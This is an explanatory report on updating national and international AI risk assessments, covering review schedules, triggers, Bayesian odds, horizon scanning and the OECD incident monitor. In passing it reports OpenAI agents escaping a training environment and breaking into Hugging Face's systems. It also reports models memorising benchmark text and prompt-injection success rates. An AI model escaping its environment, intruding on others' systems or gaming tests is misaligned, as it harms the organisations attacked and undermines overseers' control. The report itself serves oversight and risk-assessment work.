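# Updating a Society-Level AI Risk Assessment from Recent Events

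## What a society-level AI risk assessment contains and why it needs updating

A society-level AI risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and how severe the main harms from artificial intelligence are for a country or the world. Governments, regulators, international bodies and research groups write them, mostly so that ministries, emergency planners and companies know what to prepare for first. "Risk" here has its engineering sense, the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences. *Name it to tame it*, a short guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a bigger risk if many people live nearby.

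The risk picture is the assessors' current overall statement of these likelihoods and severities, along with how sure they are. A pathway is a route in the risk picture from an AI capability or failure to a large harm, such as AI-enabled cyberattack or loss of human control over AI systems. An update is a change that assessors make to the risk picture because of new evidence.

Much AI assessment work is narrower, covering a single model or the company behind it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for instance, describes a public dashboard that grades models and their providers on four categories of risk, using the models' scored answers to benchmark questions. Users can choose how much a model's raw capability counts towards its grade, which can substantially change the ranking. Such grades can also become outdated. According to *The science and practice of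 proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a model's estimated risk may shift over its life cycle as new information comes in.

Adding up model grades would not show the risk to a country, because model capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves", as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. To estimate harm from a capability score, an assessor also has to know who would misuse the model, against what target and through which steps. The risk to a country can therefore rise while every model stays the same, because more people use the models or because hospitals delay patching their software. It can also fall while models improve, if defenders get the better models first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls the full set of pathways by which AI endangers society the "societal threat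 landscape" and says that most current methods struggle to map it.

A model assessment usually informs a decision about that model, such as whether to release it, and the next model prompts a new assessment. A society-level assessment has no such trigger, so nobody has to update it unless someone decides in advance when to do so.

### The forms it takes

The simplest form of assessment is a narrative. For example, on 1 July 2026 the UN (2026) released the Preliminary Report of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the first comprehensive report is to follow in 2027. According to UN News (2026), the preliminary report's themes include economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. A narrative can explain causes and disagreements, but readers may finish a long one without knowing whether its writers think the danger has grown in the past year.

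Some risk assessments rank risks against each other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) polled 272 experts to rank 24 AI risks, and governments rank risks of every kind. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its National Security Risk Assessment. Officials place 95 risks, including pandemics and power cuts, on a grid of likelihood against impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25% (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). Officials score the "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years ahead for malicious acts, because malicious threats can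 change much faster.

The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one that weakens security or the economy over years, and covers it in the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a separate document on 26 such risks, rather than scoring it on this grid like the others. Officials must then show how AI worsens the sudden emergencies in the main register. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the technology ministry also keeps its own AI risk register, which includes scenarios of losing control of AI.

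Other bodies issue warning levels, such as the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which keeps an AI "barometer" with nine components. NL Times reported that the number of red flags on it had risen from two to four in six months. The report behind the change came out on 5 March 2026, according to *Privacy and Data Protection*, a blog by the law firm Stibbe. All four flags concern oversight: the registration of algorithms, an overview of incidents, the legal powers of supervisors, and standards for AI systems. The barometer can therefore worsen without any new harm, which is reasonable for a regulator, but readers could easily mistake it for a count of damage.

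IMD, a Swiss business school, runs an "AI Safety Clock" to show the danger of uncontrolled AI. In March 2026 it moved the clock two minutes forward, to 18 minutes before midnight (IMD, 2026). In September IMD's *AI Safety Clock* still stood at 18 minutes, although OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. An outsider cannot tell from the clock whether IMD had considered that attack and judged it unimportant, or had not reviewed the clock since.

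The last form is a probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10% within the next decade", in a post that appears in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. A number like this doesn't show the reasoning behind it, but it has a deadline and reflects small changes in the estimate. For example, an official could more than triple an estimate, from 6% to 20%, without leaving the British 5–25% band.

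### Words for the evidence

Broadly, an event is anything that happens that might be relevant to the risk assessment, such as an attack, a surprising test result, or a new law. In the OECD's public monitor, which gathers AI events from the news, an event is a cluster of articles about the same occurrence.

The monitor's two main labels have exact definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An AI incident is an event, or a chain of events, in which an AI system causes harm, directly or indirectly, through the way people develop it, through its use or through a malfunction. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

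- injury or harm to the health of people;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the AI system "could plausibly lead to" such harm and need not have caused it. The OECD's *Dutch Privacy Authority Warns of Rising AI Risks and Urges Immediate Regulation* (2026) classifies the Dutch regulator's March warning as a hazard rather than an incident. It explains that weak oversight could plausibly lead to discrimination or psychological harm, but that the news described no concrete case in which AI had caused either.

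A near miss is an event that stopped short of serious harm because a remaining barrier held or because of luck. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm, so the two definitions would produce different totals for the same year. The rest of this report uses the OECD's definition. Under it, one event can still be an incident with respect to one harm and a near miss with respect to another. An example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. Common Dreams describes OpenAI's models escaping their training environment during an exercise and attacking for days, until Hugging Face raised the alarm. The break-in was an incident for Hugging Face and arguably a near miss for the larger harm that people fear from uncontrolled AI, with Hugging Face's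 own detection as the barrier that held.

A trend is the direction and pace of change in a series of measurements over time. Exposure is the amount of AI use, or the number of runs, in which incidents could have occurred. Suppose a country records 10 incidents in one year and 20 in the next, while AI use triples. The count has doubled, but the rate per unit of use has fallen by a third. A society-level assessor needs the count because it measures how many incidents people suffer, but only the rate bears on whether the systems have become safer to use.

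### The odds rule

Two more terms allow assessors to turn evidence into a revised number. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable that observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule that joins them is a form of Bayes' theorem:

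*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that your neighbours are on holiday, and you notice a heap of post on their doormat. You would expect this 60% of the time if they were away and 10% of the time if they were at home, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The new odds are 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. Next you notice that their car is gone on a weekday morning. They drive to work, so the car would be gone about as often either way. The ratio is about 1, so your estimate should stay at 60%, even though an empty drive seems to suggest a holiday. Then you hear music through the wall. If that is a tenth as likely when they are away, the ratio is 0.1, which lowers the odds to 0.15 and the probability to 13%.

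The strength of the evidence depends on comparing the two cases. People tend to ask only how well an observation fits the story they have in mind, and the empty drive fits that story perfectly.

### An invented risk picture

The following example is invented, with figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. In it, a national panel tracks three pathways over the next five years and counts a harm as severe or serious if a single event causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

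| Pathway (invented example) | Probability within five years | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Severe AI-enabled cyberattack | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Serious loss of control | 2% | 1 to 49 |
| AI-enabled biological attack | 1% | 1 to 99 |

The panel needs the threshold so that its members can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. The five-year window is equally part of the claim. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over five years is about 4% over two. On the British scale, the first figure falls in the 5–25% band and the second in the band below, so a careless change of window would make the risk seem to have fallen.

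Evidence of the same strength changes the probabilities in the three rows by different amounts. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the cyberattack figure from 10% to 25%, loss of control from 2% to 5.8% and the biological attack from 1% to 2.9%. The ratio almost triples the two low probabilities but raises the higher one by a smaller factor.

### Almost nothing to count

Insurers can price car accidents because so many happen, but the harms in the invented example are rare by design. At a steady 2% per five years, a serious loss of control would happen about once every 250 years, and AI systems of the present kind have existed for only a few years.

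Under the odds rule, a quiet period provides little evidence about risk. Suppose one panel member puts the probability of loss of control within five years at 2% and another puts it at 10%, and the five years then pass without it. The first had given that outcome a probability of 98% and the second 90%. The likelihood ratio is 1.09, which favours the first member only slightly, so the two can go on disagreeing in good faith. Loss of control itself would settle the disagreement, but too late to prevent it. According to the summary in beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, a central concern of the UN panel's Preliminary Report is that governments need evidence to act well, but clear evidence may arrive only after the time to act has passed.

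Assessors have to infer large harms from smaller events, tests of AI systems and trends. Each inference assumes a link between the evidence and the large harm, and that assumption may be wrong. For example, a model's ability to find software flaws in a laboratory is evidence about cyberattacks, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether attackers lacked that skill or something else. Touzet and colleagues conclude that, because data are sparse and change is fast, risk models need constant revision as evaluations, incidents and deliberate attempts to break AI systems produce results. The methods for doing so are unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and Raman, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, lists how to integrate evidence and how to validate a model among the open questions, and calls for institutions that can maintain and update risk models over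 time.

### Overreacting and failing to notice

An assessor with such indirect evidence can overreact to news, changing the assessment more than an event's likelihood ratio warrants, or can miss changes and let the assessment go out of date.

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. In the weeks around the release, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described some well-known forecasters as more alarmed than ever, including one who expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. A sceptic replied that the METR report "is missing too much",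 and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is also alarmed, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. The redactions are a reason for outsiders to revise their risk assessments less than they would with the full data. Some revision is still justified, because people who had seen the data reached the conclusion and an Anthropic co-founder accepted much of it.

The case against overreacting is also partly commercial. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* argued in September that stories of extinction are vague, that the misuse seen so far points to crises well short of the end of civilisation, and that companies preparing to go public profit when people think their products are all-powerful. The last point is about the likelihood ratio, since a warning that executives would issue whether or not the danger was real is weak evidence. This objection applies more to a chief executive's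 essay than to an engineer's resignation, and hardly at all to a company's admission that its own model helped an attacker.

Failing to notice a change is the less conspicuous error and probably the easier one to make. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), who lead work on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 countries, describe how it happens in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They write that abilities that would have startled people a year earlier become footnotes in product updates, which makes it hard to keep a calibrated sense of the pace.

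Weak evidence can add up to a large change in a risk estimate, even without a dramatic event. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the invented 2% for loss of control to only 2.4%. Ten such observations, if they are independent of one another, have a combined ratio of about 6 and raise it to 11%. A panel that judged each one on the day it arrived, and rounded the change away each time, would still be publishing 2%.

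## How periodic reviews are organised

A periodic review reassesses the risks on a schedule, whether or not anything dramatic has happened. The best-documented example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support such a report, and the UK government commissioned it. Its secretariat is in the AI Security Institute, the British state body that tests advanced models. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Two shorter "Key Updates" followed on 15 October and 25 November 2025, and the second full report on 3 February 2026.

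### One review from start to finish

Planning for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ran from February to July 2025. The report covers eight risks from general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task, down from 13 in the 2025 report. It covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is weakest there and because the UN's scientific panel looks at the wider effects of AI. It omits bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage, market concentration and the research gap between countries, which the 2025 report covered, and adds risks to human autonomy.

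A change of scope can look like a change in risk. Privacy is on the earlier edition's list but not the later one's, although nobody concluded that the danger to privacy had fallen. The narrower scope appears in a footnote. That is enough for a research synthesis, but a government that keeps a running risk assessment should carry over its last judgement on every risk it stops reviewing, with the date of that judgement.

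Next, the writers set a date after which they stop considering new evidence. For the 2025 report that was 5 December 2024, and for the 2026 report it was the start of December 2025, two months before publication. A cut-off gives reviewers a stable text to check. It also means that every risk is assessed on evidence up to the same date.

Between the 2025 report's cut-off and its publication, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) left the chapters of the *International AI Safety Report* unchanged and put a note of his own at the front. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach, and that readers should take account of this when they read the risk assessments. He added that nobody yet had evidence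 about o3's effects in the real world. This is a good way to handle late evidence because readers can see what changed and who judged it important, and nobody has to reopen chapters that dozens of people have already checked.

The writers also need a rule for what counts as evidence. They did not insist on peer review, because the field moves too fast for it. Instead Bengio lists six signs of a high-quality source:

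- it makes an original contribution;
- it engages with the existing literature and interprets it accurately;
- it discusses objections in good faith;
- it describes its methods and examines the choice of them;
- it states its limitations;
- it has influenced other scientists.

The sixth sign puts new evidence at a disadvantage, since a paper needs months to influence anyone. A company's account of how its own model broke into another firm would lack several of the six signs, yet it could be the most important document of the year. The list is better suited to synthesising research than to monitoring events.

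More than 30 people wrote the 2026 report. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These firms know the systems best and also have the most to lose from an alarming chapter. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so no reviewer could block a sentence. A US official sat on the 2025 panel, but the United States does not appear in the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries. Its absence may have mattered, since most of the leading developers are American.

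As Chair, Bengio has final responsibility for the text. Governments do not approve it, and their nominees give only technical feedback. According to the disclaimer, the content does not necessarily match the views of any single contributor, including the Chair. This arrangement lets experts who disagree publish together, but it leads them to describe their disagreements instead of agreeing on probabilities. The executive summary gives no probability for any of the eight risks. The 2026 edition includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for progress to 2030, but these cover what AI will be able to do, not how much harm will follow.

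The writers also make no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for China, the EU and Saudi Arabia to nominate people to the same panel. Readers learn, for example, that several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, but they have to decide for themselves how much more likely an attack has become and what to do about it.

The International AI Safety Report comes out in time for international AI summits. The interim version was published for the Seoul summit, the 2025 report for Paris and the 2026 report for India. Summits guarantee an audience of ministers, but their dates are unrelated to when the evidence changes.

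The announcement of a review can also describe its findings differently from the report. The report states that AI agents can "reliably" do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the official announcement, states that they can complete some tasks that take "multiple hours". Both may be true at different success rates, but a minister who reads only the announcement will get a very different idea of the technology from one who reads only the report.

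### Why the interim updates came

By October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had concluded that a yearly report was too slow, because significant changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks". In the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, they reassessed only the areas with substantial new evidence, which were AI capabilities and their implications for biological risk, cyberattacks, jobs and human oversight of AI. The November update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) covered safeguards and company risk management.

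Even a short update can be out of date by the time it is released. The October text reported that the best models scored over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. By the day of release the figure had passed 70%, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The new figure went into the press release because the text was already final. A caveat in the update itself probably matters more to a risk assessor. Researchers had found that up to 35% of the text in some models' answers matched the benchmark's own text word for word, which suggests that the models had memorised part of the test.

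The faster updates also get less review. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies reviewed the 2026 report, in addition to the advisory panel. The October update had the panel too, but its acknowledgements list only five other people who commented, and those in the November update list only three.

Both updates also came late in the cycle. None appeared for more than eight months after January 2025, and then two came out within the 16 weeks before the next full report. The *Second key update* (2025) page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, revised on 1 June 2026, lists only two updates since January 2025. No third seems to have come out by early December 2026, so the February 2026 report has had no official supplement in a year when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Some of the effort may have moved to the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs.

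### What delay costs

Researchers often measure AI progress by task length, the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems had gone from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year at a 50% success rate, which implies a doubling a little over every four months. If task length doubles every four months, then the true figure exceeds the published one by a factor of

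*2^(age of the evidence in months ÷ 4)*

| Age of the evidence | Doublings missed | True task length ÷ published task length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 |
| 14 months | 3.5 | 11 |

A report's age is best counted from its evidence cut-off rather than its publication date. The 2026 report was already out by a factor of 1.4 on the day it appeared, and by a factor of 8 by December 2026. The 2025 report, whose cut-off was December 2024, remained the latest full edition until February 2026, when its evidence was 14 months old. Distribution adds further delay. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, published in The Standard in September 2026, covered a launch of the 2026 report at a university in Kenya and gave the figure of 700 million weekly users as though it were current.

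These factors depend on the assumed doubling time. If it were seven months, year-old evidence would be off by a factor of 3.3, which is smaller but still large.

Some of the delay happens before any assessor sees the evidence. Inc. Russia (2026) summarises a letter that the heads of the AI Security Institute sent to the British prime minister and published on 30 November. They warn that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. If the lead is four months, an assessor who looks only at public models is another doubling behind at the assumed pace. Tests also take time to build. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building and that an OpenAI model solved the first time the institute used it.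 Task length would have grown 2.4 times in those five months at that pace.

An eightfold error in task length can cause a much smaller error in a risk estimate, depending on how strongly capability is linked to harm. The invented national panel from earlier put the chance of a severe AI-enabled cyberattack within five years at 10%. Suppose its members treat each doubling of task length as evidence for such an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The three doublings missed in a year's delay then have a combined ratio of 1.3³, or about 2.2, and the panel should be publishing 20%. If the members think attackers lack something other than skill, such as a motive or a way to collect ransoms, they might choose a ratio of 1.05, and the estimate would rise only to 11%. People dispute the link between capability and harm much more than they dispute the doubling time.

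Delay can also hide improvements. The November update reported that prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model hidden or misleading instructions, succeeded less often against newer models, although attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. A country relying on older figures would overestimate this danger.

### Four other designs

Other bodies organise their reviews differently. The table compares the International AI Safety Report with the UN's scientific panel, the UK National Risk Register, the AI Security Institute's trends reports, and Anthropic's Risk Reports on its own models.

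| Design | How often | Who decides the content | What prompts an extra publication | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with two updates in late 2025 | The Chair and independent writers | Substantial new evidence, in the writers' view | Policy recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly, plus thematic briefs | 40 experts | Emerging or fast-moving issues | Prescriptions for policy |
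| National Risk Register | 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026 | Government officials | Officials' own judgement | Classified detail |
| AI Security Institute | No fixed interval | Government scientists | A new model or test result | Requirements for developers |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | February and August 2026 | The company | New models get separate reports | Whatever the company withholds |

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 with a mandate to report annually, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA*. The General Assembly wanted reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, and the panel will issue thematic briefs in between, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The panel's seven domains cover much of what the International AI Safety Report dropped, and it considers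 benefits as well as risks.

Bengio chairs one of these two reviews and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa, so an official should not treat agreement between the reviews as two independent pieces of evidence. The rule against prescription is harder to follow in a brief about a recent event. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* presented the September 2026 brief, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, as a call to shift the focus of governance from models to agents.

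The National Risk Register gives a likelihood band for each risk, which the scientists avoid doing. It omits much of the reasoning because it is the public version of a classified assessment. Outsiders can see that a score has changed but often not why, and officials may have changed their minds long before the next edition shows it. The register assesses malicious acts over two years, which is short for government planning, but if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in that time. At that rate, officials who score an AI-enabled attack are making a forecast about systems very unlike the current ones.

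The AI Security Institute can move faster because it reports its own measurements, which it can also repeat. On its website, it reports that recent open models, which anyone can download, match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Repeated measurements like this are more useful for updating a risk assessment than a single striking result, because the method stays roughly the same while the models change.

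The institute depends on companies for access, however. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports in autumn 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers. The minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements. If access lapsed, a missing result could be mistaken for a sign that there was no danger. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The institute issues warnings more freely than the scientific panels do, and in a November letter it told the prime minister that AI-driven research could speed up progress sharply in 2027. According to Inc. Russia, it also admitted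 in the letter that this was conjecture, that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress, and that many of its figures came from the developers' own estimates.

Developers have the best evidence and the strongest stake in how people interpret it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists Anthropic's Risk Reports for February and August 2026, and its April safety reports on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The six-month interval is shorter than any government's review interval, but two new models still appeared between the Risk Reports.

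Each developer also writes the rules it judges itself by. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and a company that never states this can call almost any finding acceptable. Some companies had also weakened their commitments between versions without explaining why. The grades predate Anthropic's Risk Reports and cover only written policies, so companies may do more in practice.

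Outside reviewers can correct for this only as far as the company lets them, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's findings showed. A national assessor should give more weight to a developer's admission of dangerous abilities than to its conclusion that the remaining risk is low, because the company would probably write that conclusion whether or not it was true.

### Schedules and triggers

Assessors who work to a schedule are less easily rushed into conclusions. They look at the whole period together, including small findings that never made the news and risks that people have stopped talking about. But they also respond late, sometimes because of unlucky timing. The UN panel had only just published its preliminary report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The panel addressed the attack in a brief in September, but if it could publish only annual reports, it would have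 had to wait until 2027.

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a review outside the schedule. It can cut the delay from months to weeks, but much depends on its wording. If the condition is "a major incident", press coverage will in effect determine which incidents count as major. An AI system that escapes from a laboratory will then start a review, while a steady rise in AI-assisted fraud may never do so, even if it does more harm.

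Triggered reviews also tend to follow bad news, which biases the estimate even when every update is correct. Suppose that each year brings the invented panel one alarming event, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for a severe cyberattack, and two reassuring findings with a ratio of 0.7 each, such as evidence that defenders are patching faster. These almost cancel out, because 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98. If the panel meets every year and weighs all three, its estimate stays at about 10%. If it meets only after alarming events and considers only those events, it doubles the odds every year and publishes 47% after three years. If a ministry called its panel together only when a company announced a new safeguard, the estimate would drift downwards in the same way.

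The simplest remedy is for the panel to consider everything that has happened since its last review, including reassuring findings, whenever an event triggers a new one. It also helps to write triggers as facts that someone can check. "An AI system enters an outside organisation's computers without permission" is a better condition than "a serious loss-of-control event", because the panel would first have to debate whether an event met the second.

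A shorter schedule reduces the need for triggers. If a panel publishes every three months and needs one month to go from evidence to publication, its evidence is never more than four months old, so its figures for task length are out by a factor of 2 at most. A yearly report with a two-month lag can be out by a factor of 11. The drawback of a shorter schedule is less thorough outside review, as with the Key Updates. A reasonable compromise is one full review a year with wide consultation, and short quarterly updates that cover only what has changed. If each pathway also carries the date when the panel last looked at it, readers can tell a considered "no change" from neglect, which they cannot do with IMD's clock.

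Some subjects can go much longer between reviews. AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects on society, published its first report in five years on 10 November 2026. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, the study found that international talks on AI safety had made no progress and that summits and declarations were fragmented and not legally binding. A five-year interval would be far too long for tracking task length, which at the assumed pace doubles 15 times in that period. It is much less of a problem for treaties, because there have been few of them.

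Triggers work only if somebody watches for the conditions between reviews. Few governments publish what they watch, but some outside groups monitor events publicly, such as Sentinel, whose forecasters scan the news every week.

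## Finding developments by horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Assessors use it between reviews to check whether a trigger condition has occurred, and at each review they use the results as a list of things to discuss.

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory from issue-centred scanning. Exploratory scanners search widely for the first signs of issues that nobody has listed yet. Issue-centred scanners follow issues they already know about and look for signs that each one is or isn't growing.

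A national AI panel needs to watch for indicators of the pathways already in its risk picture. Indicators are observable signs, named in advance, that a pathway is becoming more or less likely. An indicator for AI-enabled cyberattack might be that criminals start selling a tool that breaks into company networks without human help. The panel also needs to explore, because it cannot name indicators for a pathway it has never thought of.

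Australia's International Biosecurity Intelligence System, a web application, is a good example of issue-centred scanning. It collects news, research and social media posts about animal and plant diseases, which registered experts then filter. According to Wintle and colleagues, it picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that oyster businesses that had closed because of the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The report of an outbreak at one distant farm became useful to Australia because somebody asked how the virus had got there.

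The idea of a "weak signal" goes back to Igor Ansoff, a business strategist who argued in 1975 that firms should start preparing for a threat while the evidence is still vague, taking cheap steps first and more expensive ones as the evidence improves. In conservation, the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland has led a scan every year since 2009, the first published as *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout et al., 2010). The method has changed little since, so it has a longer public record than most.

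### A structured scan by experts

Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues used a modified Delphi technique for the 17th conservation scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. In a Delphi exercise, experts score a list of items privately, learn what the others think, and then score again. The panel's 26 members narrowed 96 submitted issues to the 15 published.

| Step | What the panel did | Bias that the step counters |
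|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Each member submitted two to five issues, after consulting about 700 people in total | Noticing only what one's own circle talks about |
| Anonymous scoring | Members privately scored 88 issues from 1 to 1,000, each using one of three differently ordered lists | Deference to senior colleagues, and fatigue towards the end of a list |
| Novelty check | Organisers removed issues that more than 55% of members had already heard of | Preference for familiar topics |
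| Investigation | Each member researched four or five issues that other people had submitted | Attachment to one's own idea |
| Discussion | Members debated 35 issues at a workshop | Judging on partial knowledge |
| Second scoring | Members scored each issue again, and the 15 with the best median ranks went into the article | Sticking to a first impression, and the pull of one extreme scorer |

Organisers often ask non-experts to investigate an issue. Wintle and colleagues explain that non-experts have fewer preconceptions, and that the experts will contribute their knowledge at the workshop anyway.

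Private scores need some arithmetic before anyone can combine them, because people use a scale differently. In an earlier scan of biological engineering, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, converted each score like this:

*standardised score = (score − that person's average) ÷ that person's standard deviation*

Suppose one member's scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 50, and another's average 400 with a standard deviation of 200. If the first gives an issue 750 and the second gives it 600, both have a standardised score of 1, so their preferences count equally. In raw points, the second member's preference would count four times as much, because their score is 200 points above their average rather than 50.

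The issues also have to be about equally broad. A topic such as "regulation of bioengineering" includes dozens of narrower ones and tends to outscore them all, but is too vague to act on. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues therefore sent members one example at five levels of detail and asked for submissions near the middle level. In AI, "AI and crime" would be too broad and one fraudulent phone call too narrow, while "criminals rent out AI agents that negotiate ransoms" would be about right. After ten years of scans, the organisers wrote in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, had been the most successful.

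In a second bioengineering scan, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested further precautions. They did not let the person who had proposed an issue speak until at least three others had. They also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The two secret proposers got four issues into the final 20, an average of two each, compared with about half an issue across all 38 participants. This is encouraging, but two people are a tiny sample, and they may have been good at proposing issues anyway.

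The workshop changed the results a lot. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 after the first round. Kemp and colleagues interpret this as evidence that discussion shifted people's views. Some of the shift may instead come from a change in scorers, since 38 people scored the first round and only the 25 who came to the workshop scored the second. Either way, an issue's place on the list depends heavily on who takes part. The 2020 list also differed substantially from the 2017 list, and half of the 2020 participants were new.

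Selecting developments for their novelty makes sense for a journal article but is risky for a government. The 2026 conservation panel excluded six submissions about funding cuts because the cuts were already happening and well known, though they could do more damage to wildlife than anything on the final list. An AI panel that followed the same rule would drop AI-enabled cyberattack as too familiar. The panel should add the results of an exploratory scan to the existing risk picture and keep following the familiar pathways separately.

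### The OECD's AI monitor

A workshop once a year cannot keep up with the news, and for this reason some organisations have automated the search. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD runs, starts from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. The Monitor retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day, and processes them in five steps:

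1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards.
2. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated, using the OECD's definitions.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them replaces it, and an event with no qualifying article drops out.
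4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type and severity of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini judges whether the event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

This order keeps costs down because the larger model processes only what the smaller one passes on, but no later step can recover an event that the smaller model wrongly discards. The vote among articles can also misclassify an event. If three newspapers repeat an early report that a faulty system might have hurt someone, they will outvote a fourth that confirms the injury, and the event will remain classified as a hazard.

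The Monitor runs daily and collects articles for four days after an event. This captures the peak of media coverage, but the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. A scandal that unfolds over months could therefore appear several times, with later facts missing from its first entry.

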